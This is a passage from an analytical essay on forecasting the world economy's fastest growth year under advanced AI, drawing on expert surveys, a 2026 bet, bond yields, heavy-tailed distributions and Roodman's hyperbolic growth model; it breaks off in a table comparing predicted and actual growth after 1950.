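The second and fourth rows show that disagreement about growth for a given level of AI progress accounts for more than sixty times as much variance as disagreement about the progress itself. Among AI experts, the shares of variance are 31.1% and 0.4%. Karger and colleagues conclude that, contrary to Cunningham's claim, experts disagree mainly about AI's economic effects.

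The finding is weaker than the ratio suggests, partly because respondents may have imagined different things under the same label, as the researchers acknowledge. "Rapid progress" has no upper limit, so one respondent may have pictured AI that only just meets the description and another AI that far exceeds it. The method would treat the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think this effect was small, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

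The dates are a larger problem for the long-run forecasts. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the growth forecasts extend to 2049. Two economists who both assume slow progress until 2030 could still disagree about AI in 2045, and the method would again count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about the economy.

The result also depends on how much respondents' growth forecasts differ between scenarios. If economists think that rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, giving it a 40% chance rather than 10% changes their overall forecasts little. The paper gives an invented example with larger differences. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2.0% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Their disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11% of the variance, and their disagreement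 about its effects accounts for 3.1%.

Cunningham could therefore still be right about forecasters who all accept that sufficiently advanced AI would transform the economy. Most of the economists in the survey do not accept this, so better evidence about AI's abilities would do little to change their growth forecasts. The comparison with the regular panel also suggests this.

### A bet on 15% growth by 2033

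*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of three bets, made in August 2026, on whether US output per head will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked a total of $240,000 that it will not. Each bet is between two people, at odds of 4:1.

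| Fast-growth side | Stake | Opponent | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |

The result depends on official US figures for inflation-adjusted output per head. In some quarter up to the end of 2033, output per head must be at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter that ended a year or more earlier. Comparing it with that earlier peak excludes rebounds. The population figure counts only people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

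The bettors will adjust the payments for inflation, and the fast-growth side can collect as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter. If the first estimate of growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for a later official estimate before settling. Nobody has deposited any money, so each bettor relies on the others to pay.

The odds imply a break-even probability of 20%. For every dollar it stakes, the fast-growth side gains four dollars with probability *p* and loses one with probability 1 − *p*, so it breaks even on average when 4*p* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 0.2. If all five care only about their expected winnings, then MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen each think the chance is at least 20%, and Moll and Ho each think it is at most 20%. The odds don't show how far each person's estimate is from 20%. Moll's could be 15% or 0.1%, and MacAskill's could be 25% or 80%.

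The break-even probability rises if an extra dollar is worth less to people when they are richer. Suppose fast growth would make each bettor 50% richer, and someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. Winning four dollars would then be worth only about $2.67 in today's terms, so the fast-growth side would need a probability of at least 27% to break even. The other side would lose its money only if it had also become richer, when the loss would matter less, so it could accept the bet at any probability up to 27%.

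MacAskill's position is different, because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other catastrophic risks. He might think such donations would be unusually valuable in a world of very fast growth, or that they would come too late. People also bet to draw attention to a view or to show that they are serious about it. For someone who can comfortably lose $10,000, those motives may matter as much as the expected profit.

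The bet and the survey disagree less than they seem to. If output per head grew by 15% in one year and 2% in each of the next four, the five-year average would be 4.5%. That is within the typical economist's range of 1.2% to 5.5% for total growth in 2025–2029 under rapid progress. But 20% is still a high probability for an event that requires such growth by 2033, because the average economist in the survey gave rapid progress itself only a 14% chance by 2030.

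Caplan's bet against explosive growth concerns a much larger event, with a threshold of 30% growth for the whole world, but runs until 2043. The fast-growth side could easily win the 2026 bet while Caplan also wins his.

### What real interest rates can reveal

Far more money is at stake in bond prices than in any of these bets. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin (who also worked on the survey) and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that investors who expected AI to cause explosive growth would demand much higher real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation, than they do.

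People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save, because an extra $100 means more to them now than it will then. They prefer to spend more today or to borrow, so interest rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to lend.

Economists describe this with the Euler equation. Suppose someone saves one unit of consumption today and consumes it next year with interest. At the best level of saving, the satisfaction lost today equals the satisfaction gained next year. If consumption grows at rate *g*, this condition gives

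1 + *r* = (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*)^*γ*,

where *r* is the real interest rate. Impatience, *ρ*, is how much less people value a given satisfaction because it comes a year later. The exponent *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. For small rates the equation is approximately

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an example with *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1. The real interest rate is 1% + 2% = 3% when people expect growth of 2%, and 1% + 30% = 31% when they expect growth of 30%. If *γ* were 2, the approximation would give 5% and 61%.

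People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so a 5% annual risk of extinction would raise the real interest rate by about five percentage points. Low real rates are therefore evidence against a market consensus that AI will soon bring either explosive growth or extinction.

The example of 31% is for people who are *certain* that consumption will grow by 30% over the coming year. A small chance of explosive growth in the distant future has a much smaller effect on the rates that investors can observe today. The calculation below extends the example to a thirty-year bond. Consumption grows by 2% a year for twenty years. For the last ten years it either continues to grow by 2% or grows by 30%. The real rate on the bond then follows from

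(1 + *r*)^30 = 1.01^30 / E[1/*G*],

where *G* is the size of consumption after thirty years relative to today, and E stands for the average over the two possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. *G* is 1.8 in the ordinary future and 20.5 in the explosive one.

| Chance of the explosive decade | Real rate on the thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
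| 100% | 11.7% |

A 10% chance of an explosive decade raises the interest rate by only about a third of a percentage point. The bond's price depends almost entirely on the ordinary future, because people in the explosive future are so rich that the bond's payment is worth little to them. Bond prices can therefore show that investors are not close to certain of explosive growth, but are much less useful for telling a 10% chance from none.

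Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% in 2025. That is lower than the rate in the first row of the table, where explosive growth has no chance of happening. A probability can't be negative, so at least one of the example's other numbers must be wrong. People may be more patient than the example assumes, or an ageing population may save more. An error of half a percentage point in any of these would hide a 10% chance of explosive growth. Changes in real rates after important news about AI would be more informative than their level, though government borrowing and central bank decisions also affect them.

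Another objection to the argument is that the incomes of people who buy bonds may not grow at the average rate. If AI replaces workers, many people could expect to lose their income and would save more, which would push interest rates down. But most financial wealth belongs to people who own a lot of capital, and they would probably gain the most from an AI boom. Firms would also want to borrow heavily to build data centres, power stations and robot factories, which would push rates up whatever households did.

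Another objection is that investors may not have thought much about explosive growth. The usual reply is that anyone who has could profit from their mistake by borrowing at a low fixed rate for thirty years or betting that long-term bond prices will fall. If enough people did this, interest rates would rise until they reflected the new information.

That reply is weaker here than for ordinary mispricing. An investor who is right about growth in the 2040s might have to hold a losing position for many years before anyone else agrees. If the explosion does come, the profit arrives when the investor, like everyone else, is already much richer. Bonds are therefore an unattractive way to bet on explosive growth, for the same reason that the bond is insensitive to it.

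### From shorter horizons to the century's peak

None of this evidence translates directly into a probability for the world's fastest year before 2100. The survey and the bet concern the United States, and the US economy could grow very fast without the world setting a record. Suppose the United States makes up a quarter of the world economy at market exchange rates. If its output per head grew by 15% and its population by 0.5%, the fast-growth side would win its bet. But if the rest of the world grew by 3% that year, world output would grow by about 6.1%, which is less than in 2021.

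The world could also set a record while the United States grew at an unremarkable rate, if robots and factories spread fastest in a country with cheaper energy or fewer restrictions on building. The Euler equation has a similar limitation because it concerns the consumption of people who buy bonds. During an industrial explosion, an economy might invest most of its extra output in more machines, so consumption would grow much more slowly than GWP.

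The dates these sources cover matter at least as much. The survey's US forecasts end in 2049, the bet ends in 2033, and a thirty-year bond bought in 2026 matures in 2056. A person who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2070s could consistently accept low growth forecasts for 2045–2049, bet with Moll and Ho, and buy long-term bonds.

A forecast for one period is also hard to convert into a forecast for the fastest of many periods. The economists gave a 0.9% chance that US growth would average more than 10% in 2045–2049. Suppose they would give the same answer for each of the fifteen five-year periods from 2026 to 2100. If the periods were independent, the chance that at least one would exceed 10% would be about 13%. If the same fact about AI determined growth in all fifteen, so that either every period exceeded 10% or none did, the chance would still be 0.9%. The survey had no question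 about how the periods are related, so the economists' answer is compatible with any chance between these two.

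## Why the upper tail of the distribution is heavy

A forecaster can expect growth of about 10% in the century's fastest year and still take growth of 100% seriously. Such a forecast has a heavy upper tail, which can arise for at least five reasons. First, the economy might follow one of two very different regimes. Second, the forecast is for the highest growth rate among many years. Third, nobody knows which growth model is right. Fourth, feedback can turn a small difference in how an economy works into a large difference in its growth. Finally, a group forecast combines the views of people who disagree.

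### Normal, lognormal and power-law tails

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than exponentially as *x* rises. With an exponential tail, every extra ten points of growth cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion, for instance by half. With a heavy tail, the proportional cuts get smaller and smaller. The formal condition is

E[e^(*λX*)] = ∞ for every *λ* > 0,

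where E stands for the average. The average is infinite because e^(*λx*) eventually grows faster than the probability of such a large *x* shrinks. This is essentially the definition that the economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used for "fat", "thick" and "heavy" tails alike. Terminology varies, and Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of such distributions in environmental economics, keep "fat" for the heaviest kind, the power law.

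The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail that falls roughly like e^(−*x*²/2*σ*²), where *σ* is the standard deviation. A lognormal distribution has a heavy tail. The logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so a result of twice the median is as likely as a result of half the median. In a power law, the probability of exceeding *x* is *Cx*^(−*α*), so doubling *x* always divides the probability by 2^*α*.

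The table compares three distributions of peak growth, all with a median of 10% and a 90th percentile of 30%. The last two rows show how far the peak exceeds a threshold on average in the cases where it does.

| | Normal | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a peak above 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a peak above 100% | 4 in a billion | 0.36% | 1.7% |
| Chance of a peak above 1,000% | Practically zero | 1 in 26 million | 0.06% |
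| Average excess over 30% | 7 points | 18 points | 65 points |
| Average excess over 100% | 2.5 points | 35 points | 215 points |

The normal distribution also gives a 26% chance of a negative peak, which is unrealistic.

The average excess suggests a rough test for real data. A new record usually beats the old one by a little when the data are thin-tailed, as in the 100-metre sprint, but Conte and Kelly explain that the old record is a poor guide to the next one when the data are fat-tailed. The world economy's three fastest years since 1961 had growth rates within a quarter of a percentage point of each other, so its growth looks much more like thin-tailed data. Ordinary variation from year to year is therefore a poor explanation for the heavy tail in the forecasts.

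### Two regimes with different peaks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance the economy carries on roughly as before and a 30% chance it enters a fast-growth regime, perhaps because of advanced AI. In the first case, peak annual growth is lognormal with a median of 7.5% and a log-standard deviation of 0.2, so about two-thirds of outcomes fall between 6.1% and 9.2%. In the second, it is lognormal with a median of 50% and a log-standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds fall between 18% and 136%. This example ignores the floor set by growth in 2021, which would hardly affect the upper half of the distribution.

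The probability of a peak no higher than *x* is

*F*(*x*) = 0.7 Φ(ln(*x*/7.5)/0.2) + 0.3 Φ(ln(*x*/50)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. To find the 75th percentile, note that almost all of the ordinary regime lies below 15%. That accounts for 70 of the 75 points of probability. The other 5 must come from the fast regime, and since 5 is a sixth of its 30, the answer is the value that exceeds a sixth of the fast regime's outcomes. That value is 19%.

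| Chance of the fast regime | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 10% | 50% | 23% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 19% | 77% | 30% |
| 40% | 8.9% | 36% | 98% | 38% |
| 50% | 10.3% | 50% | 116% | 45% |

Raising the chance of the fast regime from 30% to 40% raises the median by about half a percentage point but nearly doubles the upper quartile. The median lies among the ordinary outcomes, where probability is concentrated, while the upper quartile lies in the sparse region between the two regimes, so the same shift in probability moves the upper quartile much further.

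This helps to explain how the upper quartile on Metaculus could fall from 76% to 29% while the median barely moved. In the example, if the chance of the fast regime stays at 40% but its median peak growth rate falls from 105% to 40%, the upper quartile falls from 76% to 29% and the overall median only from 9.1% to 8.8%. A change in the chance of the fast regime fits much less well, because that chance would have to fall from 74% to 35%, which would lower the overall median from 32% to 8.6%. The forecasters may therefore have kept roughly the same odds of an AI boom but expected a smaller one.

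A mixture of two thin-tailed distributions can look just as heavy-tailed as a true heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters here, growth rates from 10% to a few hundred per cent. Strictly, such a mixture is never heavy-tailed. If both distributions are bell curves, for example, the mixture's tail eventually falls as fast as that of the wider one.

### The fastest of many years

Taking the highest of many years raises the forecast, but it cannot make a thin tail heavy. Suppose annual growth follows a bell curve with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that the years are independent. Growth in the fastest of 75 years then has a median of 6.5% and a 5% chance of exceeding 7.8%. The chance that *some* year exceeds a very high threshold is about 75 times the chance that a particular year does, which leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. The chance that any of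 the 75 years exceeds 10% is still only about 1 in 9,000.

The maximum matters far more if growth accelerates, because the peak then depends on when the acceleration ends. Suppose the growth rate starts at 3% and doubles every five years, with a 10% chance each year that the acceleration stops for good. The acceleration has a 12% chance of lasting twenty years, which would bring growth to 48%, and a 1.5% chance of lasting forty years, which would bring it to 768%. Every further five years doubles the peak and multiplies the probability of reaching it by 0.59. The peak therefore follows a power law with *α* equal to 0.76, even though the probability of a long acceleration falls exponentially with its length.

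### Feedback close to one

Feedback produces heavy tails in a similar way. If a change of size *a* causes a further change of *fa*, which causes another of *f*²*a*, and so on, the total is

*a* + *fa* + *f*²*a* + … = *a*/(1 − *f*), for *f* below 1.

Climate scientists use this formula for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. The direct effect is about 1.2°C, and melting ice and other feedbacks amplify it. Weitzman considered what would happen if gases released from warming soils added 0.067 to the feedback. This would raise eventual warming from 7°C to about 11.5°C if the feedback started at 0.828, and from 10°C to 22.6°C if it started at 0.88.

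A growing economy has feedback too, because extra output can fund more machines and research, which raise output again. Suppose growth would be 3% without feedback. A feedback of 0.5 would raise it to 6%, 0.8 to 15%, 0.9 to 30% and 0.95 to 60%. An error of 0.05 in measuring the feedback would therefore change the estimated growth rate by less than one percentage point if the feedback were 0.5, but could double it if the feedback were 0.9.

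The tail is heavy even if uncertainty about *f* is thin-tailed. Growth exceeds *y* times its original rate only if *f* is within 1/*y* of 1, and for large *y* the probability of this is roughly proportional to 1/*y*, a power law with *α* = 1. Weitzman noted in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (2009) that even an infinitesimal probability of feedback near 1 can be enough to make the tail heavy. When *f* reaches 1, the sum has no finite value and growth accelerates until something else stops it, as in David Roodman's model of long-run growth.

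The illustration treats *f* as fixed. In a real economy, feedback may weaken as land, energy or some other input runs short, which would cut off the tail.

### Weitzman's argument about unknown variance

Forecasters also have to allow for the possibility that their model is wrong. Weitzman showed that this makes tails heavy even when the model itself has thin ones. Let *Y* be the growth of consumption between now and the distant future, measured as a change in its logarithm. Given a standard deviation *s*, *Y* follows a bell curve with a known mean *μ*. But nobody knows *s*. A forecaster has to estimate it from *n* past observations and a prior belief, which Weitzman took to be proportional to *s*^(−*k*). Averaging the bell curves over every possible value of *s*, weighted by how well each fits the data, gives the density

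*f*(*y*) ∝ [1 + (*y* − *μ*)²/(*nv*)]^(−(*n*+*k*)/2),

where *v* is the variance in the sample. This is Student's *t* distribution. Far from the centre, its density falls like a power of the distance, with exponent *n* + *k*.

A value ten sample standard deviations from the mean is practically impossible if the sample gives the right spread, but much less surprising if the true spread is several times larger, which a finite sample can never quite exclude. With ten observations and *k* equal to 1, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations above the mean is 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for the bell curve. With a hundred observations, the chance is only about four times the bell curve's.

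Weitzman's main concern was economic collapse. He proved that, as people get poorer, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of such poverty falls, so the amount people should give up today for one certain unit of future consumption is infinite. He called this the dismal theorem. To get a finite amount, he assumed a minimum level of consumption, which he derived from what people pay to reduce their risk of death. He roughly estimated this minimum at 1% of present consumption, but a tenfold higher value of survival lowered it to 0.1%, and the amount people should give up depended heavily on which minimum he used.

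The same mathematics applies to the upper tail. If *Y* follows Student's *t* distribution, the expected size of the future economy, E[e^*Y*], is also infinite, although gains to people who are already very rich have less effect on welfare.

Conte and Kelly review several objections, including that the world is finite, so no loss can be infinite. Christopher Costello and colleagues found that society would pay between 3% and 5% of its consumption to prevent all climate damage, whether the highest possible warming was 20°C or 50°C. They assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only 20% of GDP, but Weitzman thought that 10°C to 20°C could destroy nearly everything. Stephen Newbold and Adam Daigneault found that the amount depends much more on the lowest possible level of consumption. Society should pay 10% of its consumption each year if that minimum is 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if it is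 one ten-millionth.

Larry Karp argued that the infinity disappears if people can reliably transfer consumption to the future, because their descendants then cannot become infinitely poor. William Nordhaus argued that governments could change course after seeing temperatures rise quickly. *Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test for infinite means to estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. It found support for the theorem in only one of three widely used climate-economy models, and mainly at low discount rates.

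Most of these objections concern what an infinite expected loss would mean for policy. They don't affect the step from an unknown spread to a power-law tail. That step depends on the prior, however, and a prior that gives very little weight to large values of *s* makes the expected loss finite. Weitzman replied that the answer would then depend on exactly how little weight the prior gave them.

For peak growth, the more important limitation is that unknown variance thickens the tail of ordinary growth far too little to match the probabilities on Metaculus. Suppose a forecaster has sixty years of data on annual world growth, with a mean of 3.5% and a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Growth of 30% is almost sixteen standard deviations above the mean. With *n* equal to 60, the density falls like the 61st power of the distance from the mean, so the chance of such a year is far below one in a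 billion.

Weitzman's argument is much stronger when there are few observations. If the relevant data are changes in the economy's growth regime, such as the Industrial Revolution, there have been only two or three. With three observations and *k* equal to 1, the chance of a result five standard deviations above the mean is 0.8%.

### Combining forecasters who disagree

A group forecast can have a heavy tail even if no member's forecast does. In the example with two regimes, the 70% and 30% could be shares of forecasters instead of probabilities, with 70% of forecasters certain of the ordinary regime and 30% certain of the fast one. Averaging their distributions gives the same combined forecast as if every forecaster put 30% on the fast regime.

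The combined forecast is wider than its members' forecasts because it includes their disagreement as well as their individual uncertainty. If it averages everyone's distribution with equal weight, its variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. For example, if ten people each have a standard deviation of 1 point, but their means have a standard deviation of 10 points, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of just over 10 points.

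*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in a survey of ten growth experts, including Daron Acemoglu, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones. Nine of them also answered eleven test questions whose answers the researchers knew. The researchers scored each expert for accuracy and for informativeness, which is higher when the stated ranges are narrower. Halving the informativeness score roughly doubles the width of the range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

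The experts' informativeness scores ranged from 0.29 to 1.13, with an average of 0.83. Pooling the experts with equal weights gave a score of 0.27, lower than any single expert's, so the pooled ranges were very roughly three times as wide as a typical expert's. But the pool comfortably passed the accuracy test, which three of the nine experts failed. Dropping those three and weighting the rest by their test scores raised the pool's informativeness to 0.46. So some of the extra width was unnecessary, but most individual ranges were still much narrower than the equally weighted pool's ranges, which passed the test.

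### Why the mean is fragile

The mean of a heavy-tailed distribution depends strongly on outcomes that nobody can judge. In the example with a 30% chance of the fast regime, the mean is 8.3% if every peak above 10% counts as exactly 10%, much as the survey of US growth capped its forecasts. Raising the cap to 100% gives a mean of 22%, and raising it to 1,000% gives 30%.

The Metaculus forecast of February 2025 is far more sensitive, because 5.8% of its probability is above 10,000% growth. That adds at least 580 percentage points to the mean, or fifty times the median. If all of that probability were at 100,000%, it would add 5,800 points. No evidence about the world economy could help anyone choose between these figures.

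Under some models, the mean doesn't exist. In a power law, doubling a threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^*α*. If *α* is above 1, each doubling of the scale adds less to the mean than the last, and the mean is finite. If *α* is 1, as in the feedback example, each doubling adds the same amount. In the example of accelerating growth, where *α* is 0.76, each doubling adds 18% more than the last. The sum has no limit in either example.

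Physical limits on production would make the mean finite, but its value would then depend mostly on where those limits lie and very little on the likely outcomes. Medians, quartiles and the probability of growth above 30% avoid this problem.

### Forecasts from twentieth-century data

Forecasts estimated from modern growth data have much narrower ranges. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, used output per head from 1900 to 2017 in 113 countries that together produced 96% of world output in 2017. They removed fluctuations shorter than about fifteen years, then split each country's path into a common global trend and the country's position relative to it. They let the global trend's growth rate drift slowly and simulated the next hundred years.

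The researchers' median forecast was for world output per head to grow by 2.0% a year over the century, with a 67% chance of an average between 1.1% and 3.0%. After a hundred years, people would be 3 times as rich at the low end of that range and 19 times as rich at the high end. The researchers considered the range very wide, and it is for a century's average. But a century with ten years of 30% growth and ninety years of 2% growth would average 4.5%, well above the range.

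Other long-run forecasts are similar. In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) compared an econometric method with the expert survey that Davidson used, which had a central estimate of about 2% a year. Both showed substantially more uncertainty than climate studies usually assumed. For total US output, NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* reports median growth of 1.5% a year and a 68% range from 0.7% to 2.3%.

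Long-run averages can't give the peak directly, and even a century of data contains little information about how much the trend can change. Müller and colleagues' estimate of how strongly the global growth rate drifts was almost the same as the assumption they started with, and the more drift they assumed, the wider their forecast range became. They also tested the method on three past periods within the same growth regime, starting in 1977, 1987 and 1997. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well, but those from 1977 were too optimistic about many countries' growth relative to the global trend.

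The data contain even less information about a regime that has never occurred. Suppose a fast regime has a fixed chance of beginning each year. The table shows how likely it is that none would have begun in the 118 years from 1900 to 2017, and how likely one is to begin in the next 75.

| Chance of a start each year | No start in 118 years | A start in the next 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% | 7% |
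| 0.5% | 55% | 31% |
| 1% | 31% | 53% |
| 2% | 9% | 78% |

The record is good evidence against an annual chance of 2% but very weak evidence against one of 0.5%. Someone who initially considered an annual chance of 0.5% and no chance at all equally likely should still give the 0.5% hypothesis a probability of 36% after 118 uneventful years. The record also can't show how fast the economy would grow in the new regime. If the fast regime requires technology that did not exist before this century, its absence from the record is even weaker evidence.

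Statistical models can also produce extreme outcomes that the data do not support. When Rennert and colleagues extended the Müller forecasts to the year 2300, a few simulations had growth of more than 5% a year throughout. That would raise the average person's income more than 800,000-fold, to above $10 billion. They attributed such results to the model's assumptions and capped them in consultation with James Stock.

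For each length of time, the cap was the fastest growth any country had sustained or a rate from the top of the expert survey, whichever was higher. The historical record over fifty years was 7.0% a year, in Equatorial Guinea. The cap changed fewer than 1% of the simulated values at the top, and it was a reasonable choice for estimating climate damage. But using it to forecast peak growth would partly assume the answer, because the question is whether the world could grow faster than any country has before.

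### Ignorance and carelessness as explanations

The upper tail of the Metaculus forecast remains heavy even without the most extreme answers, some of which may be careless. Leaving out all the probability above 10,000% in the February 2025 forecast lowers the median from 11.5% to about 10.9% and the upper quartile from 76% to about 55%, but the chance of peak growth above 30% is still about one-third.

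Bringing that chance down to 5% would require discarding about a third of the forecast's total probability, equivalent to sixteen of the 46 forecasters. For the August 2026 forecast, it would require discarding about a fifth, or ten of the 52. Carelessness on that scale is possible, since the same website's forecasts contradict each other on related questions. But many of the participants would have to have been badly wrong, because a few silly entries could not account for that much probability.

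Ignorance is a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't justify ignoring the tail, because a probability should reflect what the forecaster doesn't know. Someone who can't tell whether AI will transform the economy shouldn't rule out a fast-growth regime.

But we can't determine how heavy the tail should be from ignorance alone. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of the fast regime puts the 75th percentile at 8.8% and the 90th at 10.3%, while a 40% chance puts them at 36% and 98%. Someone could defend either forecast by saying that the future is uncertain, so choosing between them requires evidence about the fast regime, from earlier accelerations in growth and from how machines could change production.

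## Extrapolating ten thousand years of accelerating growth

World economic growth has sped up enormously before, which is the main historical reason to think it could do so again. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, but in ancient times doubling took centuries. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Davidson's colleague Roodman (2020) compiled estimates of gross world product (GWP) back to prehistory, in 1990 dollars at purchasing power parity. The averages below are calculated from his figures.

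| Period | Average annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 21 years |

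Growth slowed in the first millennium CE and has slowed again since 1973, but the large increases came closer together. Davidson noted that growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. A third tenfold increase would bring growth to 30% a year.

Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimated population of four million multiplied by $400 a head, a conventional value for bare subsistence. Between then and 1500, he had income estimates for only the years 1 and 1000, and he filled the gaps by assuming that income per head rose and fell with population. That assumption is probably wrong for the Black Death. In his series, income per head falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, but historians think that Europe's survivors became richer.

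The early population figures come mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who insisted that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted in Roodman, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, 2020). Other published estimates rarely differ from each other by more than 30%, but later authors often copied or adjusted earlier estimates, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. One database built for climate research puts the possible error at 100% in 10,000 BCE, 75% in the year 1 and 25% in 1700.

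Errors of this size greatly affect the earliest growth rates but barely change the overall pattern. If output in 10,000 BCE was half of Roodman's estimate, growth over the next five thousand years was four times as fast as the table shows, but still only about 0.02% a year. No plausible error is large enough to explain the gap between that and 3%. The early data are therefore good enough to show that growth accelerated, but much less reliable for judging whether it did so smoothly or in jumps.

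### The equation that reaches infinity

The simplest equation for accelerating growth is

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*),

where *Y* is GWP, *t* is time in years, and *a* and *b* are constants. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, *g* = *aY*^*b*. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is constant and the economy grows exponentially. If *b* is 0.5, the growth rate doubles every time the economy quadruples. Growth of this kind, with *b* above zero, is called hyperbolic.

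Collecting the *Y* terms on one side and integrating gives

*Y*^(−*b*) = *Y*₀^(−*b*) − *abt*,

where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start. The right-hand side shrinks steadily and eventually reaches zero, at which point *Y* is infinite. This happens when *t* = *Y*₀^(−*b*)/(*ab*). Since the starting growth rate *g*₀ is *aY*₀^*b*, the time left is

*t* = 1/(*bg*₀).

With 3% growth and *b* equal to 0.5, infinity is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or 67 years, away. Most of the acceleration comes near the end. (The growth rates in this table are instantaneous, so they compound to somewhat more over a full year.)

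| Growth rate | Years from the start | Size of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1 |
| 6% | 33 | 4 times |
| 12% | 50 | 16 times |
| 30% | 60 | 100 times |
| 300% | 66 | 10,000 times |

An economy can't become infinite, so the equation must stop holding by the date when it predicts infinite output. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of a Friday the 13th suggests they were partly joking. Annual population growth in fact peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

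The equation also can't predict the century's peak growth rate, because that depends on when physical limits or delays stop the acceleration. In the example, growth peaks at 12% if the acceleration stops when the economy is 16 times its starting size, and at 300% if it stops at 10,000 times.

Roodman discussed several things the equation leaves out. New techniques take time to spread, but in the equation every improvement raises output everywhere at once. People would change how much they invest as the world changed. Production also needs energy and natural resources. When he added depletable resources to a simulation of accelerating growth, output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He hoped this was unrealistic, but it shows that a model can reproduce the historical acceleration without output becoming infinite.

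### Roodman's model

Roodman wanted a version of the equation that allowed for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. His model is

d*Y* = (*sY*^(1+*B*) + *δY*) d*t* + *σ*√(*Y* × *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*.

The first term represents hyperbolic growth, with *s* and *B* in place of *a* and *b*. The second allows for a constant rate of loss, such as when people forget useful techniques. In the last term, d*W* is a small random shock at each moment, and *σ* sets the scale of the shocks' effect. A shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth, so one bad century can delay a take-off by much more than a century. Roodman chose this form for the random term partly because it makes the equation solvable, and he acknowledged that it might misstate how large a role chance played in history.

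He then found the parameter values that made the recorded history most probable. His preferred version used 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with only about one per decade after 1950 so that short-term booms and recoveries would not obscure the long-run pattern. It gave a *B* of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes about 3.5 times as large.

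Simulations of the fitted model from 10,000 BCE onwards produced a wide range of alternative histories, including some in which output became infinite thousands of years ago. Actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. When the simulations start from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years on either side, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. The model gives a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043. Roodman took these dates as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, not as literal predictions.

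The uncertainty about ancient output hardly affects the forecast. Scaling the data up or down by the error ranges from the climate database keeps the median date of infinity between 2043 and 2050. Other choices matter more. Using every year after 1950 moves the date to 2073, and fitting the model to population instead of GWP moves it to 2175. Extending the data back to a million BCE gives 2041 or 2060, depending on how many recent years are included. The 2060 version also implies that humanity a million years ago had only about a 2% chance of ever taking off.

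### The missing acceleration since 1950

The fitted model predicts growth poorly for the period with the best data. The table compares growth in Roodman's GWP series with the growth his equation implies, without its random term, given the size of the economy at the start of each period.

| Period | Growth implied by the equation | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
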